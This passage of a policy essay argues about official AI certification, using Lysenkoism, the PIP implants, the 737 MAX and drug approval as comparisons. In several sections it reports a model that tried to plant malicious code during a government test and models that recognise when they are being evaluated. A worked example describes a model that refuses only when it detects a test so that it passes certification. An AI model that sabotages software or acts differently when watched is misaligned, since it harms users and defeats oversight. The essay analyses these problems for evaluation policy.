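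One such test uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask for a speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it, then check whether the model helps equally with both. The tester doesn't have to decide which side is right. The method works badly on questions of fact, since a model that treated Mendel and Lysenko alike would pass even though Lysenko was wrong. The truthfulness principle is supposed to deal with such cases, but applying it requires somebody at the agency to decide what is true.

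Vought's guidance set no test questions and no pass mark. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her criticism is fair if the aim is to find biased models. The same weaknesses make the guidance a poor tool for enforcing a doctrine, although an official could exploit its vague terms to punish a company.

An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation, but the seller can still sell the same model to everyone else. The guidance doesn't cover general standards for testing AI, so it gives officials no authority over what outside testers look for. It also expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The government is setting this content rule as a customer, but it is a very large customer, and a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model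 might change the one the public uses.

### An order about a name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on websites and in letters, reports and other documents that are not law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged and uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the new official term also applies to spam filters.

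The definition could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, but Congress would have to pass it.

Trump has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", which sounds a little like Lysenko's 1935 remark about class enemies in science, but the consequences have been very different. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on the State Department's and Energy Department's websites more than two months later. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. The new name implies a judgment about how capable these systems are, but nobody has to accept that judgment to publish a test that contradicts it.

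### The values in every safety standard

A Chinese or Russian official could reply that every safety standard contains value judgments, and that their own standards at least make them explicit. There is a lot of truth in this. Halden's limit of 30 break-in tasks depends on a judgment about how much danger people should accept in return for a more useful model. European legislators regulate hiring tools partly because they think unfair hiring is wrong, and China's list of discrimination risks, which covers sex, age and health, would not be unusual in EU regulation. Western developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, often under rules that no legislature has voted on.

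People have to use their values to decide which harms to test for and how much risk to accept, but they shouldn't need those values to read the result. Someone who thinks Halden's limit is absurdly strict can still count the tasks Tern completes and get the same number as Halden. But a scorer who doesn't care about China's national image can only judge whether an answer harms it by guessing what an official would think.

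This difference is one of degree, because people also disagree about what counts as discrimination. A safety test has to be repeatable, but it also has to measure something that could hurt people whether or not the government objects to it. Two testers searching for the same list of banned words will get identical results, even if the list is purely political.

Reporting political and safety results separately would help buyers, whatever they think of the values being tested. A Chinese hospital that knows only that a model scored 95% can't tell whether the failed 5% of answers insulted the state or gave the wrong dose of a drug. Under the Russian plan, the FSB and FSTEC would check the security of models for government systems separately from the values test.

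## Can an official certificate crowd out independent testing without banning it?

It can, because independent testing requires someone who wants the result and someone who will allow the test. A certificate can leave buyers with little reason to pay for a second opinion, while outsiders who would test a product anyway may have no access to it. PIP's breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX both had official approval, and the approval process missed the fault in each. Drug approval has stayed much more open to challenge. For AI, researchers have documented that outside evaluators get limited access and depend on the companies they judge, but nobody has shown that buyers test a model less because it has a certificate.

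### When a second test stops being worth the money

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to spend $20,000 on its own security test of Tern, the invented model from the first section. There is a 10% chance that Tern has a flaw leading to a break-in that costs $1 million, and the test would catch such a flaw 80% of the time. On average, the test would save

0.10 × 0.80 × $1,000,000 = $80,000,

so it is well worth buying.

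Now suppose a certifier approves Tern. If the certifier is good, and only 1% of the models it approves have such a flaw, the expected saving from testing falls to $8,000 and the hospital can sensibly skip the test. If the certifier is useless, the chance of a flaw is still 10%. But if courts treat buying a certified model as reasonable care, the hospital might have to pay only $100,000 after a break-in, and its patients would bear the rest of the loss. The hospital's expected saving is again $8,000, so it skips the test. A fall in testing after certification therefore doesn't show whether the certificate is any good.

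Buyers may test too little even when the certifier is competent. If 1,000 hospitals use Tern and the same flaw would hit all of them, one shared $20,000 test would save them about $8 million in total. But a hospital that paid for the test alone would save itself only about $8,000, so each waits for another to do it.

Shared audits would avoid that problem. Brundage and colleagues say one advantage of auditing is that companies and government agencies could rely on a common assessment instead of trying to evaluate frontier systems themselves. They add that an audit would help buyers show that they had taken reasonable care. Both benefits would help a small hospital with no AI specialists, but they are also the reasons the hospital in the example stopped testing. If every buyer relied on the same audit, a mistake in it would affect all of them at once.

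Courts and legislators decide how far official approval protects a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of a high-risk medical device generally blocks patients from suing under state law over the device's safety. A year later it upheld a musician's award against a drugmaker for an inadequate warning, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. She had lost an arm after an injection of the drug. A drug company therefore has a stronger financial reason than a device company to keep looking for harm after approval.

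A presumption of conformity, like the one in the EU's AI Act, is weaker than a liability shield, and buyers remain free to run other tests. The presumption is more likely to affect the supplier, which gains nothing legally from testing for a danger the standard leaves out.

### Access, fees and training for the test

Some academics, journalists and worried users will test a product even if no buyer pays them, but they need access to it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse early access, limit the number of questions testers ask or withdraw the model. A government can also cut off access, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

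A certifier paid by the companies it judges may also lose a client whenever it finds a serious fault. Many such certifiers still do honest work, because a good reputation is worth money. But Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

A developer may also train its product for the official test. Suppose the test consists of 100 published break-in tasks, and Halden trains Tern to refuse those tasks and close variations on them. The number Tern completes falls from 40 to 2. A university then writes 100 new tasks, and Tern completes 38 of them. The danger has hardly changed despite the better official score, and only someone using a different test can discover this.

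Volkswagen deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University came across the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anybody can borrow or rent a car.

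### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, needed a certificate from a notified body to sell its implants in Europe. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to assess products under EU law. PIP commissioned the German company TÜV Rheinland to carry out the assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017).

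According to *French PIP/TÜV decision*, by the law firm CMS, TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality management system and its design dossier, the file that describes the product. It did not check what was inside the implants. In *PIP breast implants*, a statement on the litigation, TÜV Rheinland stresses that it never tested them and that it certified what EU rules required for this type of device. The approved specification called for medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled implants with a cheaper industrial gel. PIP knew in advance when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence.

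Doctors were the first to notice a problem. *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (Jeanneaud, 2013) reports that they were seeing abnormally high rupture rates. The French regulator received reports about the implants' safety, asked PIP for explanations and got inconsistent answers. Its inspectors visited the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. By then PIP had been selling implants for almost two decades, and about 300,000 women had received them.

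PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in December 2013, and TÜV Rheinland points out that it was one of the victims. Courts have disagreed about whether it should have noticed the fraud. A court in Toulon held it liable in November 2013 for neglecting its "duties of checking and vigilance", but an appeal court reversed that decision in July 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports the company's argument that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

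The EU's top court had meanwhile ruled on a notified body's duties. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) presents the ruling as a defeat for patients, since certifiers need not inspect the products and may rely on the manufacturer's data. Taylor Wessing's lawyers thought certifiers could still face claims if they had culpably failed in their duties. Both readings could be right, because a certifier with no general duty to inspect products may still have to respond to signs of fraud.

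In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found such a sign in PIP's purchasing records. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court saw an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If the supplier invoiced it for only 5 tonnes, the rest came from somewhere else. The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, in a case involving more than 13,000 women. Three months later an appeal court in Paris dismissed many other plaintiffs' claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The conflicting judgments went back to the highest court, which issued four more decisions in May 2023.

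The rules for certifiers changed more clearly than the law on their liability. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices.

The PIP implant case is good evidence that a well-documented factory can be certified while making a bad product. It is weaker evidence that certification displaces independent testing. A laboratory could have bought an implant and analysed the gel, and surgeons who saw the CE mark had little reason to ask for that. But surgeons rarely send implants to a laboratory, certified or not. Doctors could still report ruptures to a regulator that had not issued the certificate and had no need to defend it.

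### The Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation model that Stuart Russell recommends for AI depends on a regulator that understands the design it approves. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoint a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff in this way for the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected how the plane handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly force the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

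The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design it had first approved in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, later found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the process dealt well with separate changes to the older design but did not adequately assess how they worked together. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the certification documents it submitted, and it did not consistently update its safety assessments as the software changed.

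*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of what Boeing knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing was not required to share the test result.

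In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan. Another representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

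In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, who were supposed to speak for the regulator, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure" from the company, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that this pressure caused anyone to stay silent about MCAS.

No one in the certification process kept the Boeing 737 MAX from flying. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realized the crew should cut power to the tail control, but the captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day the same plane crashed with 189 people on board. After an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157, authorities in China, the EU and Canada grounded the model before the FAA did. It was worth having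 other regulators with their own power to act, though they did so only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

The two investigations disagree about delegation. The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and could no longer supervise Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays closely involved. It blamed a shortage of FAA specialists and the agency's poor knowledge of MCAS. The panel's chairman pointed out that American airlines had lost only one passenger to an accident in more than ten years under this system. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails. But a regulator can't supervise work on a system it hardly knows about, so the panel's condition is demanding.

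The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act took effect on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the act penalises supervisors who interfere with the employees representing the agency.

In 2019 the FAA also took over the final check on each new MAX, which is separate from approving the design. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that from September 2025 Boeing and government inspectors did these checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that it would hand the work back to Boeing. Alternating is a sensible way to compare two inspectors, but Boeing's staff knew they were being compared, so good results during the trial are limited evidence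 of what they will do afterward. Government inspectors are fallible too. They were issuing the final certificates for the MAX when a panel flew off a nearly new one in January 2024.

In the MAX case, independent testing was displaced by missing information and delegation, rather than by a ban or a shortage of buyers for a second test. Most airlines and pilots could not check MCAS because they did not know it existed. The FAA, which should have tested it independently, had passed much of the work to Boeing, and warnings from Boeing's own employees stayed inside the company.

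### Why drug approval stays open to dispute

Drug regulators also issue an official verdict, and companies may not sell a new medicine without their approval. As Brundage and colleagues recount, the United States began requiring approval before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and required proof that drugs work after the thalidomide disaster. Yet researchers keep studying approved drugs and sometimes get the verdict changed.

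For example, the FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Their margin of error ran from 3% to 98%, so the evidence was worrying but far from conclusive. The FDA strengthened its warning that year. In 2010 it sharply restricted the drug, and European regulators suspended it. Independent researchers then re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions.

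The outsiders may have been wrong about rosiglitazone, but official approval did not stop them from publishing. The agency responded, and it changed its mind again when better evidence arrived later.

Several features keep drug approval open to outside scrutiny. Approval usually depends on a narrow question, often whether a drug works better than a placebo. Doctors and insurers also want to know whether it works better than existing treatments, so they have reason to want more trials. Companies must register most trials and report their results, and the FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. Researchers can study patients who take a drug without its maker's permission. Other countries' regulators make their own decisions, and in the United States approval generally doesn't protect the maker of a brand-name drug from patients who sue over a missing warning.

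Companies accepted some of this unwillingly. Nissen and Wolski could find many of the rosiglitazone trials because the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had posted its results online after settling a lawsuit over another drug. Before such rules and settlements, companies often left unfavourable trials unpublished, and some results are still missing. Without this disclosure, outside reanalysis would have been legal but mostly impossible.

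Drugs are easier to check independently than AI models because a drug stays the same after approval. The rosiglitazone that researchers analysed in 2007 was the same molecule that the FDA had approved eight years earlier. An AI company may update a model several times a year and then withdraw it, so a critic trying to repeat an official test may find that the tested version is no longer available.

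### How much access outside AI evaluators get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing of frontier AI as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had only ordinary user access, and a few had early or deeper access under one-off confidential contracts. Companies sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without inviting the testers back. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

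*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some information from inside the model and lets them retrain it on their own examples. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter all of the model's internal workings.

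A calculation shows why the level matters. A language model writes one small piece of text, called a token, at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens a 40% chance once it has written the ones before. The chance of the whole answer is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 9,500. A black-box evaluator would have to ask the same question about 29,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate the figure from a single run. The method works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks of checking, but it turns an expensive search into a cheap one.

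Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice, which came out two months after Sonnet 4, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week or so, evaluators can try standard attacks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. They may therefore report no dangerous ability only because they ran out of time.

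Evaluators often have to take the company's word for the rest. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured METR that the findings did not contradict its internal results. That is better than nothing, but it doesn't let METR see how OpenAI got those results.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor, and the details of its safeguards would help an attacker. A longer evaluation also takes up staff time, and the model may change so much in those weeks that evaluators are no longer testing the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, supervised access and controlled software would deal with most of the risk. They also cite work by Shayne Longpre and co-authors on the benefits of using outsiders, who bring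 different skills and methods that can expose a developer's blind spots and have no obvious stake in a good result. In October 2026 METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

Official testers can also lose access. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay on a consultancy's website, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access. This was apparently the first of the company's frontier releases that the institute had not received early access to. Anthropic did not explain the decision, which may not have been entirely its own if the unpublished American framework limits such sharing.

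The same essay describes a fairly healthy dispute between an official tester and a developer. During the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic later replayed the situation and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while its newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The company saw this mainly as better behaviour. The institute was less sure, because the newer models also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test. Both sides published their analyses, so readers could see the disagreement.

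### Which routes are documented for AI?

The evidence is uneven. Some routes have left a clear record, and others are predictions from incentives or from other industries.

| Route | Documented for AI by December 2026 | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers rely on a certificate or legal shield | Supporters of audits promote the savings on buyers' own evaluations | Buyers will stop testing |
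| The developer controls access | Most evaluators get shallow access, and some get only days | Companies will cite a certificate when they turn other testers away |
| The state controls access | Outsiders could not test Fable or Mythos while the models were off in June 2026 | Governments will restrict access for longer, or routinely |
| The company pays the evaluator | Some evaluators depend on developers for funding | Payment will soften their findings |
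| The developer trains for the official test | Test questions have leaked into training data, and some models mention being tested | Certified models will pass official tests and fail others |

Most of the documented problems are not strictly displacement, because no official assessment caused them. AI companies restricted access to their models before any government tested one, and they would have the same commercial reasons to do so if all governments stopped testing. The clearest exception is the June withdrawal, when a state order halted outside testing.

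Official testing has so far probably added to outside scrutiny. The British and American institutes tested models before release, when few other outsiders had access to them. Brundage and colleagues describe the institutes' work as part of a growing field that also includes private evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. But neither institute issues a certificate, so the record doesn't show what a hospital would do with one.

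## Where does the comparison with Lysenkoism fail?

The comparison is weakest in suggesting that an official assessment would end independent testing. The Soviet state employed every geneticist in the country and had recently imprisoned some of the best. Critics of AI assessments can usually publish, and several governments and many companies run their own tests. But AI certification looks riskier than the Soviet case in two respects. The science of testing AI is less mature than genetics was in 1948, and a rare catastrophe gives much less warning of a mistake than a bad harvest does. Having no official tests would also be dangerous, because developers would judge their own products.

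### The argument from precedent

Someone who sees Lysenkoism as a warning against official AI certification could argue as follows:

1. In 1948 the Soviet state made one assessment of heredity official.
2. That decision stopped independent testing of the assessment.
3. Because independent testing had stopped, the error lasted for years.
4. A state that certified AI models would make one assessment of their safety official.
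5. Official certification of AI therefore risks stopping independent tests and making errors last.

No published work appears to compare AI certification with Lysenkoism in detail, but writers compare AI with nuclear technology so often that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews only that literature.

The Soviet state made one assessment official when the Lenin Academy's session declared a theory correct. Testing stopped because of the dismissals and closures that followed, not because of the declaration itself. A government could endorse a theory just as firmly and let its critics keep working.

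The end of testing only partly explains why the error lasted. Vernalization spread while Lysenko's critics could still publish their trials, and the leadership kept protecting him for nine years after the scientists' letter of 1955. Officials in both periods could have had the evidence if they had wanted it. Roll-Hansen makes the more modest and more defensible claim that suppressing public criticism made mistaken decisions hard to correct.

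Applying the Soviet case to AI requires assuming that official assessments tend to displace other tests wherever governments adopt them. One case can't establish that, and drug approval is a clear exception. The comparison of Soviet sciences also suggests that a disaster on the scale of the one in genetics required more than displacement: a single patron, slow feedback and severe punishment. The argument therefore shows that displacement is possible but not how likely it is.

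RealClimate's *On arguing by analogy* (2014) explains that an analogy can't show whether a scientific claim is true, but it can disprove a general rule by supplying a counterexample. If somebody claims that carbon dioxide can't matter because the air contains so little of it, a good reply is that a little arsenic can kill. Lysenkoism is an equally good reply to anyone who thinks an assessment must be sound because a government and a national academy have endorsed it, but it can't show a hospital whether Tern's certificate is wrong.

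### Who can disagree, and who holds the evidence

Critics of AI tests are often blunt. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute about tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that most papers on scheming lack basic scientific rigour. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluations, said that AI evaluation was "in disarray". In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Iosif Rapoport lost ten years of his scientific career for refusing to take back his defence of genetics.

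Evaluators usually fear losing funding or access rather than going to prison. Sacks's remark also suggests a danger that Lysenkoism doesn't illustrate well, which is that an official who dislikes a test's findings can dismiss the whole method without replacing it with another assessment.

Several governments now have their own testers. In an interview with Lawfare, Christina Knight counted ten AI safety institutes or similar scientific offices with government backing. That is a real protection, though a smaller one than the number suggests. Suppose Tern has a dangerous flaw and each institute has a 70% chance of finding it. If three institutes work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

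0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or less than 3%. If all three run the same tasks on the same software, they will probably all find the flaw or all miss it, and the chance of missing it stays close to 30%. Hans Stubbe's repeat of the tomato grafts in East Germany was valuable because he ran his own experiment in his own institute, and did not simply read Lysenko's report.

Another difference is who controls the evidence. The Soviet state owned the farms, laboratories and journals, so the government that endorsed Lysenko also controlled most of the evidence against him. In AI, the developers control most of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, although other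 researchers could have learned a great deal from one. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) adds that companies carry out much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about their results since 2020.

The comparison fails in part because Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie resembles a developer's servers more than a government testing office. In both cases, whoever makes the claim also keeps the records. The state kept the farm's records closed, and opening them required a state inquiry in 1965. A law that let inspectors read Halden's test logs would resemble that inquiry more than the 1948 session.

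### A product and a theory of nature

Lysenko's doctrine covered every living thing, so its errors spread from wheat to medicine, cell biology and school textbooks. A certificate for Tern covers only one version of one product. If the certificate is wrong, hospitals may buy a dangerous model, but nobody has to teach false computer science, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate without rewriting a curriculum.

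The standard behind the certificate is closer to a theory. Halden's limit of 30 break-in tasks rests on the general assumption that a model with a low score on a practice network will also do little damage on a real one. That assumption could be false, and if a government wrote the limit into law, every certificate issued under it would share the mistake. Similarly, the European rules that let PIP prepare for its auditors' visits applied to every manufacturer.

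### How mature is the science of AI evaluation?

Roll-Hansen calls genetics "well established knowledge" but also includes it among "young and controversial" fields. Both descriptions are fair for 1948. Geneticists had found Mendel's ratios in many species and had mapped genes onto chromosomes, but were still unsure what a gene was made of. Soviet officials overruled results that any competent laboratory could repeat by growing peas and counting them.

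AI evaluators have much less to rely on. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models. Only about 16% included error margins or statistical tests, so readers of the others could not tell whether one model was better than another or just lucky. The review mainly examined validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests, and found that many benchmarks defined the ability they tested vaguely or not at all.

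Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and co-authors, which found that many safety benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general ability. A developer could then raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, which might also be better at hacking into hospital computer systems. The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. Hiscott cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark and released a different one.

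A newer problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to sort them. Given one random test and one random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

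Recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently in it, but the combination would badly distort a score. Suppose that Tern completes 40% of break-in tasks when nothing suggests a test, and refuses whenever it detects one. If it detects 75 of the 100 official tasks, it attempts only the other 25 and completes about

25 × 0.40 = 10.

Halden's limit is 30, so Tern passes easily, but a criminal using Tern on a real network still succeeds 40% of the time. The British institute had a similar worry about Anthropic's newer models. Lysenko's critics didn't have this problem, because measuring wheat doesn't change how it grows.

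The vernalization order of 1931 is a better parallel than the ban of 1948 because AI evaluation is immature, and officials in 1931 were adopting an untested method rather than overruling an established science. Roll-Hansen (2010), in *Epilogue to Lysenko debate*, writes that even after Lysenko moved into genetics in the mid-1930s, his claims had as much scientific authority for outsiders as his opponents' claims did. A minister reading two conflicting reports on Tern would be in much the same position. Roll-Hansen thinks subtle political, economic and ideological pressure is the present threat to science, and that direct intervention like the 1948 ban is too obviously destructive to teach us much.

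### Mistakes that give no warning

Wheat farmers see their yields every year. If the 192 state variety plots of 1935 had tested a method that cut yields by 5%, the loss would have been more than four times the standard error of 1.1% calculated earlier, so a few seasons would have been enough to detect it.

Suppose instead that a certifier puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year for models that meet its standard, and the true chance is one in 50. The probability of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is then

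0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If the certifier were right, it would be about 0.998. Somebody who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still, after 20 quiet years, give the worse one a probability of

0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.998) ≈ 40%.

Two decades of good experience would hardly have tested an AI safety certificate. This is the most important way such a certificate could be worse than Lysenko's farm advice, because a mistake in it might persist even without censorship or dishonesty.

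Casper and colleagues make the same point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. They write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after several earlier shuttle flights, and faulty seals caused the disaster.

Near misses of this kind can partly replace harvests as evidence. British testers saw Mythos 5 try to get malicious code into a real software project, and people could learn from the attempt without a catastrophe. Such evidence helps only if testers look for it and developers report it. Lysenko's career survived more than 30 harvests, so the evidence must also reach someone willing to act.

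### Demands for more evidence

If governments ran no tests, companies such as Halden would judge their own models. Casper and colleagues argue that this arrangement also corrupts the debate about whether to regulate, because the companies that regulation would affect produce much of the evidence. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and harms that have never happened leave no record. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect those harms, and while it waits, the companies have no duty to reveal what they know.

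Casper and colleagues' examples include California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". They compare such statements with the campaigns of tobacco and oil companies, which spent decades calling for more research. They also ask readers to guess the sources of three unsigned quotations: a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress opposing the California bill, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations sound alike, but people who sincerely want evidence use the same words as people who want to delay. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging the whole group by quotes taken out of context.

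The history of vernalization shows that a demand for more evidence can be reasonable. The four plant scientists who asked for more testing in 1929 were right. Unlike the tobacco companies, they wanted trials that other people could run and finish within a few seasons. An AI developer that demands proof of danger while keeping its own test results secret is asking for evidence that only it can supply.

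Casper and colleagues also distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is procedural. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and publishing independent risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, including the United States, the EU and China, fully required an independent assessment.

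Requiring a company to have a certificate before it can sell a model is a substantive rule, so the paper supports opening Halden's records more strongly than it supports licensing Tern.

Opponents can reply that premature rules make errors hard to correct. Once a law names a particular test, developers train for it, certifiers earn money from it, and the officials who chose it have a reputation to protect. The 1931 order had a similar effect on vernalization. Process rules can also contain errors of this kind. Many apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues concede can be a poor guide to risk. They answer that a badly placed threshold for registration would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration, but less so for a rule that tells developers how to assess risk, since developers may then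 stop looking for dangers that the approved method misses.

Other critics accuse AI companies of playing up risk rather than playing it down. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that their executives talk up future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Hiscott, who compares the companies with the tobacco industry, admits that the analogy is limited because some AI company leaders emphasise the dangers. She mentions the cynical explanation that these leaders want to look like the only people who can solve the problem. If playing down a risk and playing it up both count as signs of bad faith, nobody can judge how large the risk is from a company's motives.

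People can worry about AI without being impatient for regulation. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, worries about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, but is more sympathetic than most people who share that worry to the demand that policy rest on science. She writes that scientific institutions are slow because they try to establish facts that people with very different starting beliefs can all accept. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and a scientific consensus took about 80 more years to form.

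In *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, Masley (2026) grants that nobody can now test the claim that advanced AI threatens the world, and groups it with forecasts of war, which governments still have to take seriously. A certifier can count how many break-in tasks Tern completes, but has no comparable way to settle whether advanced AI threatens the world. A certificate that seemed to settle this would mislead people about what the tests had covered.

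### A label for every side

Americans on opposite sides of several disputes have called each other Lysenkoists. On 27 January 2012 the Wall Street Journal published "No need to panic about global warming", an article by 16 scientists (Physics Today, *Wall Street Journal attempts to escalate the climate wars*, 2012). In a copy held by the Parliament of Australia, the signatories described a campaign to remove Chris de Freitas from his post as a journal editor and from his university. They said the same thing had happened when Lysenko "hijacked biology", though by their own account de Freitas kept his university job.

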